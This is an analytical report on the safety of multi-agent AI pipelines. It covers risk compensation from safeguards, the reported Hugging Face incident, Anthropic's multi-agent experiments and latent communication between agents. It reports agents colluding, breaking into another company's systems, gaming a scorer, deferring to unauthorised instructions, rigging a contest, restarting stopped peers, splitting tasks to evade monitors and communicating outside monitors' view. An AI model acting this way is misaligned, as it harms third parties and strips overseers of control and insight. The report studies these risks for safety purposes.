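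Whether safeguards lower total risk depends heavily on what auto mode replaces. The table below applies the same calculation to the other tests, using the share of dangerous commands missed as a stand-in for harm. The last row describes a hypothetical reviewer.

| What auto mode replaces | Harm or misses before | Harm or misses with auto mode | Growth in use that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
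| Approval by the paid testers | 86.4% | 11.0% | 7.8-fold |
| Manual approval, flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% | 2.6-fold |
| No approval, test by Wu and colleagues | 19.7% | 14.8% | 1.3-fold |
| A reviewer who catches 95% of dangerous commands | 5% | 11% | None, since harm rises at once |

Many users were not reviewing commands even before auto mode. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that approved some shell commands in advance. The third row is the closest comparison for users who had switched the checks off. Auto mode would make their sessions safer, but a modest increase in use would cancel the gain. However, their use may grow little, because they were probably not waiting for a safeguard before using agents more.

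Auto mode has been the default for new users since August, which also changes who uses it. The flagged sessions date from when people had to choose it, and those people may have been better than average at judging which tasks to hand over.

### Longer runs, riskier tasks and rare disasters

Counting sessions is misleading if their length changes. If each action has the same chance of causing harm, and harm remains rare, a session with twice as many actions is about twice as likely to go wrong. The 2.4% figure already reflects the length of auto-mode sessions in May and June 2026, so it needs adjusting only if sessions have grown longer since then. The ninefold increase in time between interruptions does not mean that agents do nine times as much work, because they also used to continue working after people approved their actions.

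The next table starts from the flagged-session figures and shows how some illustrative changes would affect total harm, relative to manual approval.

| Growth in sessions | Further growth in length | Growth in average severity | Total harm, with manual approval at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 38% |
| 1.25-fold | None | None | 48% |
| 1.25-fold | 2-fold | None | 95% |
| 2-fold | 1.5-fold | None | 114% |
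| 1.25-fold | 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 143% |

No single change in the table would cancel the gain, but several moderate changes together would. They are likely to occur together, because a person who trusts the agent to work overnight will probably give it a larger job and more access. Severity may rise even if the task stays the same, since a mistake that someone would have noticed within minutes can do damage until morning.

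A change in the mix of tasks can have the same effect, even if use doesn't grow. Suppose a session that touches production systems causes twenty times as much harm, on average, as an ordinary one. If a company raises the share of such sessions from 5% to 20%, average harm per session rises about 2.5-fold. That cancels nearly all of the gain in the flagged sessions. The classifier would still block the same share of dangerous commands, so a company that tracked only that figure wouldn't notice the rise in harm.

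Rare disasters are even harder to account for. Suppose an ordinary serious incident does one unit of harm and a disaster does 10,000. If manual approval leads to 10,000 ordinary incidents and one disaster, the total harm is 20,000 units. If auto mode cuts ordinary incidents to 3,800 and there is still one disaster, the total falls to 13,800. With two disasters it rises to 23,800, even though there are over 60% fewer incidents.

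Current data can't rule this out. If a company sees no disaster in 10,000 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Near misses suggest that large failures are possible. In one long session, Anthropic's classifier stopped Claude from killing processes on about 2,000 computing units and from carrying out deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier worked in this case, but a miss would have outweighed many small successes.

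A shared default classifier also makes failures more likely to happen together, because any flaw in it is present for every user at once, whereas human reviewers miss different things on different days. The average number of incidents could therefore fall while the chance of many simultaneous incidents rises.

### What road safety suggests

Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because something has made an activity safer. In a classic 1975 study, Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that applies the idea to AI, reports that evidence for the effect is especially strong in NASCAR racing, but that many later studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman, found little or no effect.

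The essay gives two reasons not to dismiss the effect. Drivers take time to notice that their cars have become safer and to change their habits, so a study of only the first few years could miss much of the effect. People also gain more from taking risks in some activities than in others. A racing driver who goes slightly faster is noticeably more likely to win, whereas an airline that flew recklessly would save its passengers only a few minutes. Further safety work in aviation has therefore mostly led to fewer crashes per flight.

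The essay's model shows how compensation could be more than complete. A developer chooses how capable or widely deployed to make its system, $C$, after others have done an amount of safety work, $S$. The chance of avoiding disaster is $e^{-C/S}$. The developer's payoff is $C+k$ if it avoids disaster and zero if it doesn't, so $k$ measures how much it prefers deploying nothing to suffering a disaster. It therefore maximises

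$$e^{-C/S}(C+k)$$

Increasing $C$ raises the payoff at a proportional rate of $1/(C+k)$ and lowers the chance of avoiding disaster at a proportional rate of $1/S$. The developer stops increasing $C$ when these rates are equal, at $C=S-k$, or deploys nothing if $S$ is below $k$. Extra safety work makes disaster more likely when $k$ is positive and has no effect on the risk when $k$ is zero, because in that case the developer expands until the chance of avoiding disaster is back at 37%.

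The table below sets $k$ to 1. The last two columns add a ceiling of 3 on useful deployment.

| Safety work | Deployment, no ceiling | Chance of avoiding disaster | Deployment, ceiling of 3 | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 40 | 39 | 38% | 3 | 93% |

The first safety improvements make disaster more likely because without them the developer would deploy nothing. Once the developer has deployed as much as it can, further improvements only lower the risk. Aviation has followed this path. If aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total.

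In this model, the developer gains from the safety work even when disaster becomes more likely. As safety work rises from 1 to 4, the developer's expected payoff rises from 1 to about 1.9. The extra risk may therefore be acceptable if the developer bears the whole loss, but it becomes a problem when customers or bystanders bear part of it.

The essay doesn't claim that compensation is usually this large. Its result holds only if the developer prefers no deployment to disaster and fear of disaster keeps the developer well below the level it would otherwise choose. One reader objected that AI companies are hardly holding back at the moment. The author agreed, but thought there was a good chance this would change.

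How much a safeguard expands the use of agents seems to vary across pipelines. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed are holding back because of reliability, so a good safeguard could lead them to let agents do much more. The users who had switched off Claude Code's permission checks were holding back much less, so a safeguard should lower their risk with less offsetting expansion.

Compensation can be worse when people overestimate a safeguard, because they respond to the safety they think they have. Suppose users read that auto mode cuts harm 2.6-fold and increase their use 2.6-fold in response. If it cuts harm only 1.3-fold, as in the test by Wu and colleagues, total harm would double.

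### When competitors respond too

Competition gives companies another reason to use safety improvements to increase performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe in which companies face a trade-off between safety and performance. After a safety breakthrough, a company could become safer at the same level of performance, or it could give up some of that safety for better performance and a better chance of beating its rivals. If all the companies give up some safety in this way, competition can erase the whole safety gain.

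In this model, safety research reliably lowers risk when companies have reached a performance boundary, where further improvement is prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to have reached it, because they have no safety left to trade for performance. Among more cautious companies, small safety improvements may not lower risk at all, and only large ones are sure to.

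Total risk can rise above its original level only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and the winner of the competition depends on performance in a particular mathematical way. Modeling Cooperation considers both conditions restrictive and the outcome highly unlikely in practice. This result is more reassuring than that of the single-developer model, mainly because the two models make different assumptions about what companies gain from taking risks. In both models, the danger is greatest where caution currently limits what companies do.

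The competition model assumes that safety research doesn't move the performance boundary. That assumption may not hold for orchestration, where a safeguard that permits overnight runs could move it. Modeling Cooperation expects some compensation in this case, but probably less than among companies far from the boundary.

Other models suggest that the response could be abrupt. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms that share a risk of disaster race indefinitely if the risk is low, but don't if it is high. A safeguard that lowered the shared risk could therefore start a race. But people may not weigh risks so carefully. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which paired competitors chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Their position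 in the race affected their unsafe choices more than the level of risk or their own attitude to risk did. If companies behave the same way, better safeguards would increase risk-taking less than the models predict, although a company that fell behind might cut corners however good its safeguards were.

### Safeguards that are harder to offset

The same theory suggests which safeguards are likely to keep most of their benefit. *Notes on risk compensation* favours work that improves the safety of systems already heading for deployment more than that of the more dangerous systems companies are holding back. Modeling Cooperation likewise finds that safety improvements lower risk when they don't scale with performance. For agents, that would favour a safeguard that catches common mistakes in today's short pipelines over one that mainly makes week-long runs tolerable.

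Fixed limits on access cap how much harm an agent can do, as long as nobody loosens them. A sandbox still encourages people to use agents more, but if an agent can't reach the production database, running it more often or for longer won't put that database at risk. Auto mode has a few limits of this kind. Its classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outside parties, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

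Safeguards also have to be convenient enough for people to keep them on. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers as willing to give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. A stricter safeguard that users disable, as many did with Claude Code's permission requests, may prevent less harm than a weaker one they leave on, so some spillover may be unavoidable if a safeguard is to be used at all.

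Companies can also keep human checks for the work where a mistake would do the most harm, as the engineer at Gusto does. A company that still required careful human approval for sessions on production systems could let agents do much more routine work before total harm rose back to its old level.

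## Does training agents to work together create new dangers?

Companies can also make pipelines more reliable by training the agents themselves to delegate, share findings and follow assignments. But the same skills could help agents work together in ways nobody wants.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. These are miscoordination, where agents share a goal but fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate but people want them to compete. Training that reduces miscoordination and conflict could therefore make collusion easier.

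The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of a course on cooperation between AI systems, describes several skills as dual-use, meaning they can do both good and harm.

| Skill | How it helps agents cooperate | How it helps them collude or coerce |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (credibly binding oneself to a future action) | Agents can trust one another's promises | Agents can make threats that others have to take seriously |
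| Modelling others (working out what they know and want) | Agents can anticipate needs and misunderstandings | Agents can deceive and manipulate |
| Punishment (imposing a cost on those who break a rule) | Agents can protect a shared resource from overuse | Agents can enforce a cartel or extort concessions |

The Cooperative AI Foundation sees no clear technical distinction between cooperation and collusion. It urges great care in making AI systems better at influencing others while nobody can be confident of the systems' aims.

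An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows why the setting matters. Agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

In the other experiment, three to eight agents competed to sell goods that cost each of them the same amount, each maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. With no direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Matching is weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because sellers who compete hard also end up at the same price, close to cost. But if the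 matching was collusion, reading every private message would not have revealed it.

A standard calculation shows how punishment can hold a cartel together. Suppose $n$ sellers offer the same product and buyers choose the cheapest. If everyone keeps the price high, each seller earns $1/n$ of the total profit per round. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, after which they punish it by dropping their prices to cost for good. If another round follows with probability $\delta$, keeping the price high is worth $(1/n)/(1-\delta)$ and undercutting is worth 1. The cartel therefore holds when

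$$\delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

With three sellers, the chance of another round has to be at least 67%, and with eight, at least 87.5%. Without the threat of punishment, undercutting would always pay. A similar threat, such as cutting off any agent that sends too many requests, could have kept the job system usable.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another and attacked another company together. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

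To test how well its models could exploit flaws in software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone on a task from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Many of the tasks turned out to be unsolvable in the required way. An agent stuck on one of them discovered that it could leave notes in a service that all the agents used to install software, and it asked for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages.

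By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

The agents didn't need the attack to score well. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the ones they already had.

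The agents were surprisingly well organised. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents could place a hold on shared equipment or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

Commitment caused harm here, much as the course warns. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to delay it. Another agent pressed it to keep the promise because the result would help hundreds of others, and the first agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in.

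The same rules occasionally restrained the group. When an agent proposed e-mailing the owner of a private dataset and asked for consent or a veto, another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% joined. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which did so.

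### Unusual conditions and limited access

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes test conditions that customers would not normally encounter. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, the company had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity. It had not extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to these tests. Some agents could reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow, and participation in the message board rose with reasoning effort.

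The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

In tests after the incident, agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by up to a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also believes that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it had the benefit of hindsight because it improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Still, ordinary products probably carry a much lower risk than these tests did.

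The outside investigators had only six days on site. OpenAI set the period they could examine, and the agreed questions didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI had withdrawn the research model, so they couldn't question it. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found that these agents were often unreliable and couldn't rule out that some were deliberately misleading. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, although Wijk and colleagues report that they noted any removal important to their conclusions.

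The scale of the incident is therefore much better established than the agents' motives. The investigators could count messages and trace a sample back to the agents that wrote them, but much of what they learned about why agents joined came from AI summaries.

### Did training cause it?

OpenAI trains its models to launch subagents, divide work among them and share information through an official collaboration tool. OpenAI believes agents generalised from this training, in which collaboration helps them succeed, and began looking for other agents even when they didn't have the tool. In rare cases during training, one agent left a note in a shared system and others found it and joined in. The training process then reinforced this behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases,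 such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson gives a stronger version of this explanation, writing that OpenAI believes training agents to serve as subagents played an important role in making them defer to other agents. In its own reports, however, OpenAI attributes the unauthorised communication to multi-agent training, but lists agents' adoption of one another's goals as a separate problem and doesn't trace it to subagent training. One researcher suggested to the outside investigators that training in collaboration could explain why agents treated requests from strangers as instructions, but that question was outside the investigators' remit.

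The stronger claim is plausible, because a subagent does well in training when it carries out its assignment and may seldom have reason to ask whether the sender has any authority. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on.

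But deference seems to explain only part of the attack. According to AI-generated labels for 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were acting on an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 were trying to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't check the labels closely. Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group was not a random sample.

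Agents may have learned to seek out other agents by using the official collaboration tool, or by training in a faulty environment that rewarded them for using unofficial channels, and these two causes are hard to separate. OpenAI trained the research model while an earlier message board was already in use. If the tool was the main cause, any company that trains subagents runs a similar risk, but if the main cause was the faulty environment, better isolation during training could remove much of that risk. A clean test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without the tool, in sealed environments, and count how often each tried to contact other agents. No published account of the incident includes this comparison.

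Models from more than one company behave this way. Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs. He suspects that Anthropic trains subagents in a similar way but has no confirmation. He would worry less if most of the behaviour came from subagent training than if agents had learned coordination as a general strategy for earning reward.

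### When agents receive conflicting instructions

Agents that don't cooperate can also do damage. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they retaliated. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never resolved, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in.

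More capable agents weren't always less aggressive. Anthropic's Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace, and they could lock them out faster than weaker models could.

Some of the truces raise a different problem, because the agents decided among themselves whose instructions to follow. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to see which version of the program ran best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losers conceded gracefully and abandoned what their users had asked for. The contest ended the sabotage, but asking a person would also have ended the conflict and would have left the decision with the users.

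### How much does coordination add?

If coordination made agents far more capable, training for it would bring a large capabilities spillover as well as new risks. Anthropic compared two ways of using its Mythos Preview model to search for security flaws in open-source software. In the coordinated version, 45 agents searched 15 projects, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. In the independent version, Anthropic assigned each agent a section of code to search alone.

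| | Coordinated group | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | about 10 | about 3 |

The comparison overstates the group's advantage. Anthropic had confined the independent agents to the core code, but roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, the group found about five flaws per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from its freedom to choose where to look, which a company could also give to agents working alone. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both would find more than using either one.

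Agents can easily divide up a search for flaws, and if one misses something, the others' work is unaffected. Coordination matters more when agents have to build on one another's results, and they are improving unevenly at this kind of work. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, and all the games were poor. The older models proposed hundreds of changes to the code but combined few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview combined most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined most of its changes while its agents shared files.

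The Hugging Face incident suggests a larger gain from coordination. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that would end their own attempts, and the others used the results. A lone agent can't do that, because its run would end before it could learn from the experiment. Anderson also expects real attacks to benefit more than searches for flaws, since many agents can act before defenders respond. However, the group never found a way to fool the scorer it imagined, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of its coordination was useful and how much was a distraction.

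### How safe agents can form an unsafe group

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can be incorrigible even when each agent in it is corrigible.

An example, separate from their result, shows how this can happen. Suppose a company runs three agents and has each one restart any other that stops, to keep its service reliable. Every agent shuts down immediately when an operator tells it to. The operator stops the first agent, and the second restarts it. The operator then stops the second, and the third restarts it. If the agents check on one another every ten seconds, the operator has less than ten seconds to stop all three.

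Any one agent would appear perfectly obedient in a safety test, so someone has to test the whole group to discover the problem. It comes from a feature that engineers added for reliability, and they could fix it with a shared stop signal that every agent must check before restarting another.

Monitoring can fail in a similar way. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used Claude to split a spying campaign into pieces and assign them to subagents. The safeguards missed the campaign because each piece looked harmless. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that follow each agent separately fail against this kind of attack.

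Working in a group may also weaken agents' restraint. One agent in the Hugging Face incident recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It is unclear how much the other agents influenced it, since many of the agents were already trying to cheat. Anderson cites one study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is currently easy to limit. This spread resembles an error cascade, except that the agents pass on a justification instead of a false claim.

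### What the evidence counts against

Most reliability research has little to do with these dangers. Voting (as in MAKER), retries and fault tracing can all improve a pipeline without teaching its agents to seek out or obey others. The Hugging Face incident is not a reason to stop that kind of work.

Long pipelines need agents that keep going when something fails, and OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. But on a benchmark that rewards only success, an agent that cheats on an impossible task will score higher than one that reports that the task can't be done. This is a reason not to judge reliability by completed tasks alone. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

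The evidence bears most directly on how companies train agents to interact. Anderson expects different methods to bring different dangers.

| What training rewards | Danger | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the whole team | Deference to other agents and collusion | The Hugging Face incident, though its cause is uncertain |
| Each agent's contribution to the team | Claiming undeserved credit and hiding work from teammates | Mainly a prediction |
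| Beating other agents | Conflict, threats and exploitation | Misconduct in a simulated business competition |

The business competition is the clearest sign that the training method matters. Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals after Anthropic trained it on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. When Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Unlike in the Hugging Face incident, here we can compare models with and without the suspected training, although other differences between the models could have contributed to the change.

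Changing the method probably wouldn't remove the underlying skills. The agents on OpenAI's message board developed mailboxes, vetoes and signatures within days, apparently by drawing on general knowledge. Capable models may therefore learn to coordinate whether or not anyone trains them to. Companies have more control over which agents a model will cooperate with, and OpenAI is building training exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

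Teaching agents to distrust everyone would make them less useful. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favored the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favored the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. More suspicion would probably make these groups worse, because their members already gave too little weight to what only one of them knew. But in another experiment, agents trusted a source that kept lying to them, so no single level of trust would fix both problems.

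Agents could instead treat information and instructions differently. A subagent could consider evidence from any other agent but accept only assignments signed by its own orchestrator. The agents on the message board also used signatures to trust one another, so this rule would be a safeguard only if the company controlled who could sign. It would stop a stranger's "GO" from counting as permission, but it wouldn't prevent collusion between agents that never give each other orders, as in the pricing game. It would also make delegation more dependable, which could encourage companies to give their agents larger jobs.

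## Is it safer to build powerful AI from many small agents than from one large model?

Some AI safety researchers think part of the capabilities spillover could be beneficial, because a team of small agents that exchange readable messages should be easier to control than one equally capable large model. If they are right, research that makes such teams more reliable would steer companies towards a safer design.

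### Services instead of a single agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, contains the most detailed early version of this view. Drexler expected developers to build a growing collection of AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Many researchers had instead assumed that AI development would lead to one general agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. In Drexler's account, some services would develop new ones, so the collection could come to do anything a general agent could. He calls this model comprehensive AI services.

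Developers can test a component separately before using it, reuse it once it has proved stable, and control what information it receives and keeps. They can also have several components propose competing designs and others look for faults. This fault-finding depends on the components being different, since agents with the same knowledge and goals may be no better than one agent checking itself.

Drexler thinks these features reduce the danger without removing it. Anyone with access to such services could use them to build the risky kind of agent, and services that interact closely might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed.

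Today's agent teams fit this outline, with the important exception that their members need not be specialized models. In the pipeline that built the faulty cancellation button, the coding subagent, testing subagent and reviewer could all be copies of one general model with different instructions. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that language models had weakened part of his case by showing that one system could provide many services. A component built only to write tests can do little else, but a general model told to write tests keeps all its other abilities, and only its instructions and access rights restrict it to that task.

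### The case for language-model agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more specific argument in 2023, when developers were just starting to build agents from language models. These agents split a task into parts that people can understand and pass text between those parts. Christiano expected the agents to choose steps that a person would approve of, instead of whatever raised a measured score. He argued that people could read the text and intervene, and that developers could reach any given level of ability with weaker models, which he considered less likely to deceive them.

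Christiano thought agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). That now looks too optimistic, because in the Hugging Face incident, agents broke into another company's systems to learn how a scorer worked. However, OpenAI had trained those agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, and Christiano's argument was about agents that mostly imitate human steps.

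Christiano also argued that neglecting agents could be dangerous. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, easy improvements would accumulate unused, and a later rush of investment could make AI much more capable very quickly. He called this an overhang. Working on agents early, he argued, would use up the easy improvements and slow progress later, when AI would be more dangerous.

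Suppose better agents speed up AI by one day now and slow it by $r$ days later. Suppose also that each later day is worth $v$ times as much as a day now, because researchers will have more dangerous systems to study. The trade is worthwhile when $rv > 1$. Christiano guessed that $r$ was about 0.5 and $v$ about 2, so the gain would roughly equal the loss. He was open to values of $r$ from 0 to 0.9. If $v$ is 2, losing one day now would gain later time worth 1.8 days at the top of that range and nothing at the bottom. He thought $v$ could be much higher for work on policy.

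Christiano was therefore ambivalent. He tentatively guessed that better agents would reduce risk, but he was hesitant to speed them up for safety's sake and strongly discouraged others from trying. He thought such work was an ineffective way to improve safety because capability researchers were already looking for the same improvements. He mainly wanted to defend publishing information about what agents can and can't do.

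The overhang argument is weaker in 2026. By Christiano's reasoning, $r$ is highest in neglected areas and can be negative where investment is already heavy. Companies now sell agents as major products and train models specifically to run teams of them, so probably little of the 2023 overhang remains.

### Is a million narrow steps easier to control?

Meyerson and colleagues argue that systems like MAKER, in which agents vote on one tiny step at a time, could be safer as well as more reliable. They reason that developers can more easily confine and audit an agent that sees only one step, and that agents have less chance to collude when they vote independently. They add that small models, which can handle most of the steps, may lack the dangerous abilities of larger ones. Their experiment measured mistakes in a puzzle, so it did not test any of these safety claims.

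The argument about collusion is plausible because a cartel depends on the threat of punishment in later rounds, which an agent that stops after answering one question doesn't face. But copies of a model can still fail together without communicating. If a model has learned to insert a security flaw into a certain kind of code, all its copies may vote for the flawed code.

Splitting a job among small agents makes each step easier to audit, but it may not make the whole job easier to audit. MAKER collected at least three votes on each of its million moves, and a person who spent ten seconds on each vote would need more than four working years to check them all. Software could do this checking, but single steps may reveal little about the purpose of the whole job, as with the spying campaign that hackers split among Claude subagents.

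Someone also has to divide the task into steps. The researchers gave MAKER its strategy, and they leave open which important problems can be broken into such small steps. If splitting hard problems well requires a powerful model, the system will still contain one, and it will decide what the small models do.

### Will training preserve the readable structure?

Critics replied to Christiano that the readable structure wouldn't last. In 2023, splitting a task among agents rarely worked better than a good prompt. The critics expected developers to get better results by training agents end to end, which means rewarding the outcome of a long task and letting training shape all the steps toward it. Such training gives an agent no reason to take steps that people can follow. Christiano expected end-to-end training to add little, and written reasoning and tools to matter increasingly.

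Each side was partly right. Current agents rely heavily on written reasoning and tools, but companies also train agents to coordinate. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) identifies Kimi Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the clearest public example. Moonshot trained its orchestrator by reinforcement learning and reported that one version could run up to 100 subagents over 1,500 coordinated steps, and the next up to 300 over 4,000. As of May 2026, Zhang found no disclosure of whether OpenAI or Anthropic trained their coding agents to coordinate. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI confirmed that it trains models to launch subagents and divide work among them.

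Training doesn't have to make agents unreadable, but current methods give readability little weight. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains an orchestrator using separate rewards for task performance, cost and the completeness of its plan. The orchestrator still sets milestones and makes plans, but no reward depends on whether a person can follow them. A reward for low cost could favour terse messages that only other agents understand. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, only two evaluate individual messages, and only one of those estimates how much each message changed the result.

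Developers can also train a single model to do the work of a team of agents. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of how agents communicate, describes work by Yi and colleagues that trains one model to carry out internally a debate that several agents would otherwise hold in text. When the model is in use, there are no messages to inspect. Research on agent teams can therefore improve the kind of large, opaque model that the teams were supposed to replace.

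### Agents that communicate without words

When a language model reads text, it converts each token into long lists of numbers and stores some of them in a working memory called the key-value cache. An agent normally sends a message by turning its internal state into words, which the receiving agent processes to build its own state. In latent communication, the first agent passes the numbers directly to the second.

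Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a team that works this way without extra training. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence. The planner reads the question, then at each step feeds its last internal state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. After up to 80 steps, it passes its whole cache to the critic, which puts that cache in front of its own and continues. Only the solver writes readable text.

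Across nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming, these teams used 71% to 84% fewer output tokens and ran about four times faster than teams that communicated in text. Accuracy rose by as much as 14.6%, but not in every test. On one set of easy science questions, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 96.4% to 98.6%, while an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters and the problems were short, so the results may not hold for long tasks that use many tools.

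Other researchers are removing practical obstacles. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, connected models that had read different material. In early experiments, their method was 8.5 times faster than exchanging text and gave more accurate answers. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reduces the data sent by sharing the memory of only one of the model's layers.

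These savings weaken oversight. The claim monitor that Xie and colleagues built would have no text to check. Containment would still work, because it limits what agents do regardless of what they tell one another. An attacker could also alter the numbers in transit. Liu cites evidence from Brito and Baquero that checking the visible text can miss such tampering, and *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark to detect it.

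Latent communication has limits of its own. As Liu points out, it saves time only if handing over the data is quicker than writing and reading text would have been:

$$\frac{S}{B} + c < T$$

Here $T$ is the time that text would have taken, $S$ is the amount of data, $B$ is the speed of the connection, and $c$ is the time needed to set up the transfer, convert the data for the receiver and load it. Suppose an agent sends a 1.5-gigabyte cache instead of text that would take 20 seconds to write and read. Over a data-centre link that carries a gigabyte per second, the transfer takes 1.5 seconds, so sending the cache is much faster. At 10 megabytes per second, the transfer takes two and a half minutes, so text is faster.

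The method would therefore help most when agents run side by side in one company's data centre. It also requires access to a model's internal state, which customers don't get through an ordinary API. The companies that build the most capable models could adopt it first, while agents from different companies would probably keep communicating in text.

Twelve of the 18 methods Liu compares assume both agents run on the same model. This gives developers a reason to build teams from identical agents, but Li and Hai found that copies of one model make nearly the same errors. Faster communication could weaken the independent checks that Drexler's argument relies on.

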